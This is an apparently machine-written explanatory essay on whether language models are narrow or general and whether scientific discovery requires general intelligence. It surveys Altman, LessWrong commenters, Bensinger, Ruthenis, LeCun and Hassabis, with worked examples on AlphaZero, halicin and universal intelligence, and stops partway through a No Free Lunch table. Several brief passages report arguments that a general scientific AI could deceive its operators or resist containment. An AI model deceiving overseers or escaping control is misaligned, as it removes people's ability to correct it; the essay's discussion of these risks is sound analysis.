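# Narrow and General AI: Whether Scientific Progress Requires Generality, and What Follows for Superintelligence

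## What narrow and general mean, and how the dispute arose

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. A general system performs well across many unrelated kinds of task. Since ChatGPT came into wide use in late 2022, people have disagreed about whether the language models behind such chatbots are narrow or general, and about whether a machine needs generality to make new scientific discoveries. The answers affect estimates of when AI far more capable than people might arrive. They also affect the prospects for containment, which means keeping an AI system's effects within limits that people set.

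### The basic terms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. After enough training on a very large body of text, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, which allows it to answer questions, translate and write code.

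A model fresh from this stage contains a good deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained the usual remedy to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023. In the simplest version, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, people pick the better of two outputs, and developers feed those choices back into the model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward for a chatbot can come from human preferences, while a game-playing program's reward comes from the rules of the game.

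On its own, a language model only returns text. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or other systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers turn a model into an agent by adding code, known as scaffolding, that connects it to a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. The model can then plan, act, take in the result and plan again. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Agency and generality are separate properties, since a program that can only trade shares may act all day and a very broad model may do nothing until someone types a question.

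Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system as broad and capable as a person in cognitive work. Definitions differ, sometimes by a lot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes AGI from "general-purpose AI", and several systems already met its criteria for general-purpose AI in January 2025.

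Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. By most definitions, a superintelligence is far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive work. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), from the website of a book that warns of human extinction through AI, defines it more strictly, as something that no person or group could compete with in any practically important domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea (Salim, 2024, *What is AI superintelligence?*).

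### Two axes: performance and generality

Much of the confusion comes from treating how good a system is and how broad it is as one question. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier accounts of AGI and proposes a grid that separates the two. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The grid has six levels of performance and two columns, "narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "general" for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The placements below date from September 2023.

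| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly | None yet |
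| 4: Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is superintelligence |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so its performance on some tasks can be well above or below that rating. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code, but it was rated level 1 overall because it was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

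The grid also settles a dispute that is mostly about how to use the term AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGIs, because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was essential but replied that it has to come with performance, since a model whose code is often wrong is general without being very good. They classed ChatGPT as an "emerging AGI". Someone who reserves the term AGI for level 2 and above could agree with them about everything ChatGPT can do and still say it is not AGI.

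### Degrees of generality: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Two of the game-playing programs in the grid show why breadth needs more than two columns. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, first learned from databases of recorded games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without those records by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed what was specific to Go and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

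The method is a loop. Given a position *s*, a neural network produces **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of the final result. A search then plays out many continuations in simulation, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and from its visit counts it forms a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make this quantity small:

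*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** pulls the network's move probabilities towards those found by the search, and *c*‖*θ*‖² discourages large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the next round of training.

Nothing in the formula refers to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored, which turned each position into eight training examples. Its design also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Neither assumption holds in chess, where pawns only move forward and draws are common. AlphaZero dropped both. It used the same settings for all three games, apart from an adjustment to the random noise that makes it try unusual moves. It overtook Stockfish, a leading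 chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Generating the practice games alone took 5,000 specialised chips.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. That is a fair description of the learning method, which worked for three board games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the AlphaZero that beat the chess program Stockfish could not play Go. Each trained system was about as narrow as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even the method needs exact rules and a clear result at the end, which few problems outside games have.

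On the grid, though, AlphaZero shares a cell with Stockfish, which engineers tuned by hand for chess alone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replaced the two columns with five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the earlier scheme made generality binary.

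Even with more levels, someone must decide which tasks count and how many a system must master. Morris and colleagues left both questions open and proposed no test of their own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that the tests others had built since then did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. The question "Is a language model general?" therefore has no clear answer until the speaker names a threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* says that yes and no are both defensible answers for ChatGPT, but that Deep Blue was clearly not general.

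### How Altman put the question in 2023

Altman spoke with Fridman six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. Fridman mentioned that critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky doubted that language models could reach general intelligence, and asked whether they were really the way to build AGI. Altman thought they were part of how to build it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he then said that a system that cannot "significantly add to the sum total of scientific knowledge" is not a superintelligence. He said that adding to scientific knowledge really well would require extending the GPT approach in important ways, and that OpenAI was still missing the ideas for this.

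Altman was not certain of this. Fridman suggested that the existing training data might be enough for big scientific breakthroughs, given the right prompts. Altman answered that if an oracle told him "GPT-10" had turned out to be a true AGI with only small new ideas, he could believe it, though he would have expected to need a big one. He said that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI", but that the field was reaching a point where the exact definition mattered.

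The remark about science gives a necessary condition for superintelligence, although people often repeat it as a definition. A system that cannot do significant new science is not a superintelligence, but contributing to science is not enough to make a system one. AlphaFold, for example, contributes to science but only predicts protein structures.

### The LessWrong exchange

*What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes through the interview remark by remark. Many people who worry about AI risk write on the forum, and this writer's own work was explaining AI safety to the public. The writer found the passage on science vague but disquieting. The post describes the GPT systems of the time as relatively safe and mostly short-sighted. It guesses that the missing pieces might be long-term memory and continued learning, which could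 make such systems much more dangerous, but calls this highly speculative.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter expected most AGIs to stay quite narrow, like ChatGPT, until somebody came close to a robust AI that could improve itself. A narrow AGI is a contradiction under the definitions above, but the commenter seems to have meant systems that are useful in many jobs and still far short of superintelligence. The commenter thought the future of AI would probably resemble that of nuclear power, with peaceful use and an occasional accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The commenter also said that superintelligence would not emerge from language models and would need hardware quite unlike today's, which powerful AGIs might help design, and guessed that it would arrive in one to two hundred years.

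Another commenter objected that science needs far more generality than most tasks do. The commenter agreed that the language models of 2023 would not become superintelligent as they stood, because they kept no lasting memory after a conversation and could not work through arbitrarily long problems. But the commenter expected models to gain these abilities before long because they were so useful for research, had heard that several research groups were close to adding them, and thought that only engineering remained. The commenter predicted a mild superintelligence, perhaps a few times more capable than a person, in 10 to 30 years, and was fairly optimistic that people could make even superhuman AI safe.

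On containment, a third participant argued that a system able to significantly advance science could also invent new technologies and improve itself, and would be much harder to control than a chatbot. The commenter with the long forecast replied that this depended on the system's form. It might be a loose combination of several AGIs, or a single self-improving system with little influence outside computers.

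Counted from 2023, the two forecasts run from 2033 to 2053 and from 2123 to 2223, so they do not overlap. Neither is worth much, because one relied on an impression of how slowly hardware improves and the other on hearsay about unpublished research. The reason they differ is more useful. Both commenters thought existing language models lacked something that superintelligence would need, and the gap of a century or so came almost entirely from how hard they thought it would be to add.

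### Three claims that can come apart

The exchange mixed three claims: that language models are narrow, that science requires generality, and that a system able to do science is hard to contain. Someone can hold any one and reject the others. The table shows what follows from the first two in combination, where "narrow" means "too narrow to do science unaided if science requires generality".

| Are language models narrow? | Does science require generality? | Timelines | Containment |
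|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Superintelligence in Altman's sense waits for an advance beyond language models; the date depends on how hard that advance is | Today's models pose the smaller problem; the larger one arrives with whatever replaces or extends them |
| Yes | No | Discoveries can come soon from narrow systems, and say little about how near superintelligence is | Developers can limit what each system is able to do |
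| No | Yes | Language models may already have the breadth that science needs, which favours short timelines | The system that makes discoveries can also do much else, so limits must fall on what it can reach |
| No | No | General systems may advance quickly, but science does not depend on them | People can choose narrow systems for research and restrict the general ones |

Both forecasters belong in the top row, at least for the models of 2023, although one never took a clear position on science. Someone in that row, who thinks language models are narrow and science requires generality, can still expect superintelligence within a decade or two if the missing parts look easy to build.

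The containment column needs an extra premise, because what a system can do depends on what it can reach and how far it acts without supervision, as well as on its breadth. Morris and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a separate choice, since a developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it act on its own. They do tie the gravest risks to generality. They place worries about systems that deceive their operators mainly at the virtuoso and superhuman levels of the general column, and they expect the danger from every narrow system, including AlphaFold, to come more from what people do with it. Such misuse can still be serious, so *International AI Safety Report*, which is about general-purpose AI, also draws on evidence about narrow systems.

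## The argument that science needs a general reasoner

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave ten reasons for expecting AGI to end in human extinction. The first is largely about science. Bensinger expects people to automate whole sciences only by building general reasoners. He does not say that science cannot be done any other way, which makes his argument harder to refute with examples.

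Bensinger uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. He left open whether GPT-4 was already an AGI on some definitions and set his own threshold, STEM-level AGI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). His follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), defines this as AGI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Like many clever people, such a system might still be bad at physics because it had never learned any.

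### The premises

The argument starts with early human brains, which evolved to handle local problems such as avoiding poisonous berries and winning over powerful groups. Evolution never selected for skill at astrophysics, and the sciences are too recent for brains to have adapted to each one separately. Yet the same brains turned out to be capable of all of them. Bensinger infers that one set of abilities, which evolved for other purposes, made every science possible at once.

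This is good evidence that a general ability is enough for many sciences, but much weaker evidence that any particular science needs one, because a specialised machine might do the same work without general intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without anything like the ability people use to multiply.

AlphaGo considers only sequences of positions on a Go board, but nobody can simulate the physical world in full detail, as Bensinger points out. A reasoner therefore has to model the world at several levels and choose which level, and which parts of it, matter to the question. Suppose a drug no longer cures an infection at a hospital. The cause might be one altered protein, a change in the cell membrane, or the way the pharmacy stores the drug, and each calls for a different kind of model.

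Bensinger concludes from this that the heuristics a reasoner uses to direct its attention must be general. AlphaGo can rule out bad lines of play with heuristics that apply only to Go. A scientist faces too many kinds of problems for such narrow heuristics to be enough, and a scientist who directed their attention badly could spend a lifetime on irrelevant details.

The argument depends most on this step, which assumes that the same reasoner both chooses how to describe a problem and solves it. If somebody else has already fixed the description, solving the problem can be as closed a task as playing a board game. Bensinger partly allows for this, saying that an AI system's programmers, or the process that trains it, might solve some of these problems in advance.

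His last premise is that having all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of each alone. Progress in one science helps the others, one insight can make dozens more possible, and a reasoner that understands several fields can start new ones. This gives developers a strong reason to want a general reasoner, but it has no bearing on whether a narrow system could do chemistry.

### In principle and in practice

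Bensinger suspects that someone could, in principle, build a narrow system that matched smart scientists in all their work in one hard science but lacked the machinery for the others. He concedes the same about open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. But he very strongly expects people to find general reasoners that can do these things before they work out how to build narrow systems that can. He again cites evolution, which produced general intelligence early in the history of human technology.

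The claim is therefore a prediction that STEM-level AGI will be built before any narrow system that can do everything chemists do. A narrow system that did only one part of chemistry very well would not refute it.

Evolution is a doubtful guide to that order. It could not select for science, so any scientific ability it produced had to be a by-product of something broader, whereas engineers can aim at science directly. Bensinger cites this difference as a reason to expect AGI to overtake human scientists quickly, but it also makes narrow scientific systems easier to build. A better reason for his forecast is that each science involves many kinds of work. A system that did all of a chemist's work would have to read papers, plan experiments, write code and judge other people's claims, so it would hardly be narrow.

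If the forecast is right, AI will become able to take over a whole science at roughly the time AGI arrives. Bensinger thought in 2023 that STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away and was probably not 50 or 150. He also expected systems far better at science than people to follow soon after, and compared this with Go, where programs went from losing to professionals to being unbeatable in about a year.

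### Halicin, step by step

The search that found the antibiotic halicin gives an idea of how much a narrow system can contribute to a discovery. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict whether a molecule would stop the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing.

| Step | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
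| Question | Look for antibacterial molecules that differ in structure from existing antibiotics | People |
| Measurement | Use the growth of *E. coli*, which gives reproducible data and enough active molecules to learn from | People |
| Training data | Test 2,560 approved drugs and natural products, or 2,335 without duplicates; 120 inhibited growth | People |
| Learning | Find patterns that link a molecule's structure to its activity | Narrow model, with a design that people chose |
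| Ranking | Score 6,111 molecules from a library of drugs under study for human diseases | Narrow model |
| Laboratory check | Test the 99 most promising molecules, of which 51 were active, and the 63 least promising, of which 2 were | People |
| Selection | Favour molecules that were not yet approved drugs, differed from the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity | People, with a second narrow model to predict toxicity |
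| Mechanism | Establish that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane | People |
| Animal tests | Treat infected mice: 5 of 6 with wound infections had no detectable bacteria after a day, and all 4 with gut infections were clear after 96 hours | People |

The network made the laboratory work far more productive. About 5% of the training molecules were active, compared with just over half of the 99 molecules the network ranked highest. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different libraries, but the low success rate among the 63 molecules it ranked lowest also suggests that the network helped.

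The network ranked halicin 89th, however, so a team with money for only 50 tests would have missed it. People picked the drug from the 51 active molecules using their own criteria. The network's design also mattered, since four of the five alternative models that Stokes and colleagues compared ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th.

The network received a description of a molecule's atoms and bonds, with some computed chemical properties, and returned a number between 0 and 1. It had no model of a cell, an infection or a mouse. Before training began, people had chosen the level of description, which is the choice Bensinger's argument is about. They also narrowed a later, larger search by selecting the groups with properties typical of antibiotics from a database of about 1.5 billion molecules. The retrained network scored the 107 million molecules in those groups in four days. The team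 tested 23 of them, and eight were active against at least one species of bacteria.

Later accounts sometimes merge the two searches. Halicin came from the library of 6,111 molecules, but the review *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (2026) presents it as the product of a screen of more than 100 million. Halicin's novelty is also limited. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that it contains a nitro group, as do two existing antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole. Even so, halicin cleared the gut infection in mice faster than metronidazole did.

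The halicin project shows that an AI system can contribute to a discovery without being general. It does not refute Bensinger's forecast, because people did the project's general reasoning.

### Specialists, and people who fill the gaps

No one person did all this work either. The halicin paper has 20 authors, and McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that physics and biology turned to large collaborations generations ago, citing ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment with thousands of authors. If science is already divided among specialists, perhaps a collection of specialised machines could do it.

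Human specialists are narrow in what they know but much less so in what they can do, which weakens this comparison. Bensinger distinguishes the mental machinery for a science from knowledge of it. A microbiologist who knows no astrophysics, for example, could have become an astrophysicist. Specialists also need that broader ability in their own field, as when Stokes and colleagues investigated how halicin works by a route nobody had planned at the start. They first tried to breed bacteria resistant to the drug but had none after 30 days. They then measured gene activity and saw that genes for movement had become less active. Earlier research had linked such a change to a loss of voltage across the cell membrane, which suggested the later experiments with acidity and a fluorescent dye.

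So human specialists are poor evidence that narrow minds can do science. Still, once someone has divided the work, a narrow system can take over a whole job, as the network took over screening. Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a single general agent with many separate AI services relies on this. But somebody or something has to divide the work and combine the results.

People can do that, and in the halicin project they did. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, even when they work with far more general systems. This is a good reason to expect large benefits from narrow tools. It is a weaker reply to Bensinger, who is discussing the automation of a whole science, because a science that needs people to fill the gaps is not fully automated.

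The arrangement may not be stable. When a tool makes one step thousands of times faster, the steps that people do limit the overall speed, and developers gain a reason to automate those as well. But some steps would stay slow even if a general reasoner replaced the people. The network scored 107 million molecules in four days, whereas the tuberculosis bacteria in the halicin tests needed up to six weeks to grow into colonies that the team could count.

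Bensinger also doubts that human involvement makes a system safe. He thinks the danger lies in plans that achieve very difficult goals, and *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* adds that people who carry out such a plan without understanding it are only doing the system's physical work. This is a serious worry when an AI system makes the plans, but it hardly applies to the discovery of halicin, where the network returned scores and people planned every experiment.

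### Soares on theorem proving

Bensinger supports his timeline with a quote from his MIRI colleague Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), a response to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Soares observed that people had once thought AGI was far off because AI could not recognise images, play Go or help with programming, and that AI had since overcome nearly all of these barriers. The ones he could still name were theorem proving and really good programming, and he thought that good versions of those were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". In the longer extract that MIRI published, he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%.

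The remark could mean that a system that proves theorems well must already have nearly all the abilities of an AGI. If so, good provers should also do well at unrelated work, and attempts to build narrow provers should stall. It could also mean that AGI will follow soon after good theorem proving, whatever the two have in common. The only way to test that reading is to wait, and a gap of many years would count against it.

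The argument faced a test in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the opposite view, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

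So far the evidence favours something between the two. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including newer versions of both, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. If AGI means a system that can do most cognitive work as well as a person, these models fall noticeably short of it, but they are also far from narrow. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are so uneven.

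A model can also lead in one of the two skills that Soares named without leading in the other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but scored 164 on its scale for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is small, and both models are strong in both skills.

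A defender of Soares could say that these systems do not yet prove theorems well in the full sense. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. But if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count as good theorem proving, it is hard to see what would, short of a system that does everything mathematicians do. Soares's remark would then be close to true by definition. He was aware of this difficulty in 2021, when he noted that having to exclude "bad" versions showed how intangible the remaining barriers were.

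### Ruthenis's threshold

Bensinger treats generality as a matter of degree. He calls AlphaZero more general than AlphaGo and says human brains are not perfectly general. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a system that just misses the requirement cannot. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is the ability to form and use a model of anything, including kinds of things the reasoner has never met. On this view, nobody can make a superhuman mathematician safe by building it to do only mathematics. The fields of mathematics differ so much that inventing a new one requires the ability to master unfamiliar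 abstractions. A system with that ability could also work out how to deceive people, so an AI research assistant would either contribute nothing new or be dangerous.

Ruthenis placed the language models of 2023 below the threshold. In this account, a model can fit new details into an enormous stock of ready-made routines, but it cannot develop a new kind of routine. For example, if a prompt gives a nonsense word the value −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, the model answers 2 because it has a routine for variables. Ruthenis admitted that this limit was hard to check from outside, because a game that looks new may closely resemble games in the training data.

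The first commenter on the post replied that logic, strategy games, language and art had each seemed to need some core of generality, until engineers found ways to break them into parts. The commenter added that Turing-completeness is very easy to reach, so if intelligence has a similar threshold, as the analogy suggests, AI may have crossed it decades ago without any sudden jump in ability. Ruthenis answered that without a threshold we should expect animals to succeed by means we could not understand, but people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing. This is not very strong evidence, since we might not recognize a strategy that was beyond our understanding.

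Halicin is compatible with the threshold if people are credited with everything new in it. The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile. Ruthenis held that only general intelligence produces truly novel results, and that scaling up language models would not produce general intelligence. Both claims can be true only if Alpöge supplied whatever was new in the proof, or if today's models owe their ability to something other than scale. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anyone who concludes that Claude has crossed the threshold must then explain why the best models still fall short at Epoch's office work. Ruthenis allowed that a newly general system might be weak for a time and look much like one without general intelligence. That could explain the shortfall, but it also makes the threshold very hard to test.

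## LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

Bensinger and Ruthenis both assume that humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that nothing has it, including humans. He said so on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly contradicted him later that month. LeCun and three co-authors then argued for LeCun's view at length in a February 2026 paper.

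### The exchange

In The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (2025), LeCun mostly explained why he expects language models never to reach human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he also said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, he argued, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search many lines of play.

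Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

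The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns performance, while LeCun's conclusion concerns breadth. The grid by Morris and colleagues has separate axes for the two. The first commenter's objection to Ruthenis, that Turing-completeness is very easy to reach, also applies to Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines. Even a laptop is Turing-complete, given enough memory. Hassabis did say "learning", which is a much stronger ability than running a program that somebody else wrote. But a brain could be an approximate Turing machine and still lack the ability to learn in this way.

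The two men disagree less about the future than the exchange suggests. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in all domains, after a few conceptual breakthroughs. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. Like the commenters on LessWrong, they both think something is missing but differ over how hard it will be to supply. Someone could accept either man's view of the word "general" without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

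### What universal intelligence means

Universal intelligence has an exact definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum over every environment *μ* in a set *E*:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

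| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent: any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment: a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, as a game does |
| *E* | All environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
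| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| *Υ*(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. They also make it hard for a specialist to score well. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.1 in each of the two simple environments and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.04, while an agent that earns 0.6 in each of the simple ones and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.23. For this reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess machine Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very basic program that keeps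 a table of which actions have brought rewards.

They were unsure how well people would score. They called the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people. The theory of universal intelligence thus already included LeCun's observation about human beings in 2007, and Hassabis could accept that observation while still claiming that people are general in a weaker sense.

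The measure has serious drawbacks. No program can calculate *K* exactly, so nobody can work out an agent's true score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on which reference computer is chosen, because that determines how long each program is. It also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A system could therefore score highly and still be of little use to a chemist.

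### The 2026 paper and its alternative goal

In Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and his co-authors defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An AI system can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are inadequate.
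5. The field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead.

They answer Hassabis by denying that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they are unaware of the problems they cannot handle. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards.

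The fourth position rests on the premise that a goal for the field should be achievable, consistent and measurable. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, since no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities are not general. They reject OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", and it no longer applies if generality comes in degrees. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that a badly named goal can mislead a field, for instance by encouraging researchers to imitate people when they could aim higher.

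SAI is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. The Decoder quotes LeCun later making the same point with a line he attributes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Goldfeder and colleagues expect that, to learn quickly, a system will need self-supervised learning, in which it learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, and a world model, which predicts the results of an action.

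Speed is a sensible measure, but it needs more conditions than the paper gives. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but only with thousands of specialised chips. A system will also look like a fast learner if its earlier training contained something very similar to the new task. The researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to their own, allows for this by taking prior knowledge and experience into account. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful, so somebody still has to choose the tasks for SAI, as with the grid by Morris and colleagues.

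SAI is also a strange goal to propose while arguing against generality. A system that could learn to outdo people at anything they do would be extremely general by ordinary standards and would go well beyond most definitions of AGI. The claim makes more sense if the specialisation comes after the learning, as it did with AlphaZero, whose general method produced a separate player for each game. An SAI might likewise produce many narrow experts, and its developers could restrict each one, but the learner that produced them would still need its own limits.

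### No Free Lunch

The paper's mathematical argument against generality uses the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises them as showing that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases.

A very small problem shows why. Two forecasters see whether each of two days was dry (D) or wet (W) and have to predict the third. One, "Same", always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and the other, "Change", always predicts that it will differ. There are only eight possible three-day records.

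| Three-day record | Who is right | Probability if all records are equally likely | Probability if weather tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| D D D | Same | 12.5% | 32% |
| D D W | Change | 12.5% | 8% |
| D W D | Change | 12.5% | 2% |
| D W W | Same | 12.5% | 8% |
| W D D | Same | 12.5% | 8% |
| W D W | Change | 12.5% | 2% |
| W W D | Change | 12.5% | 8% |
| W W W | Same | 12.5% | 32% |

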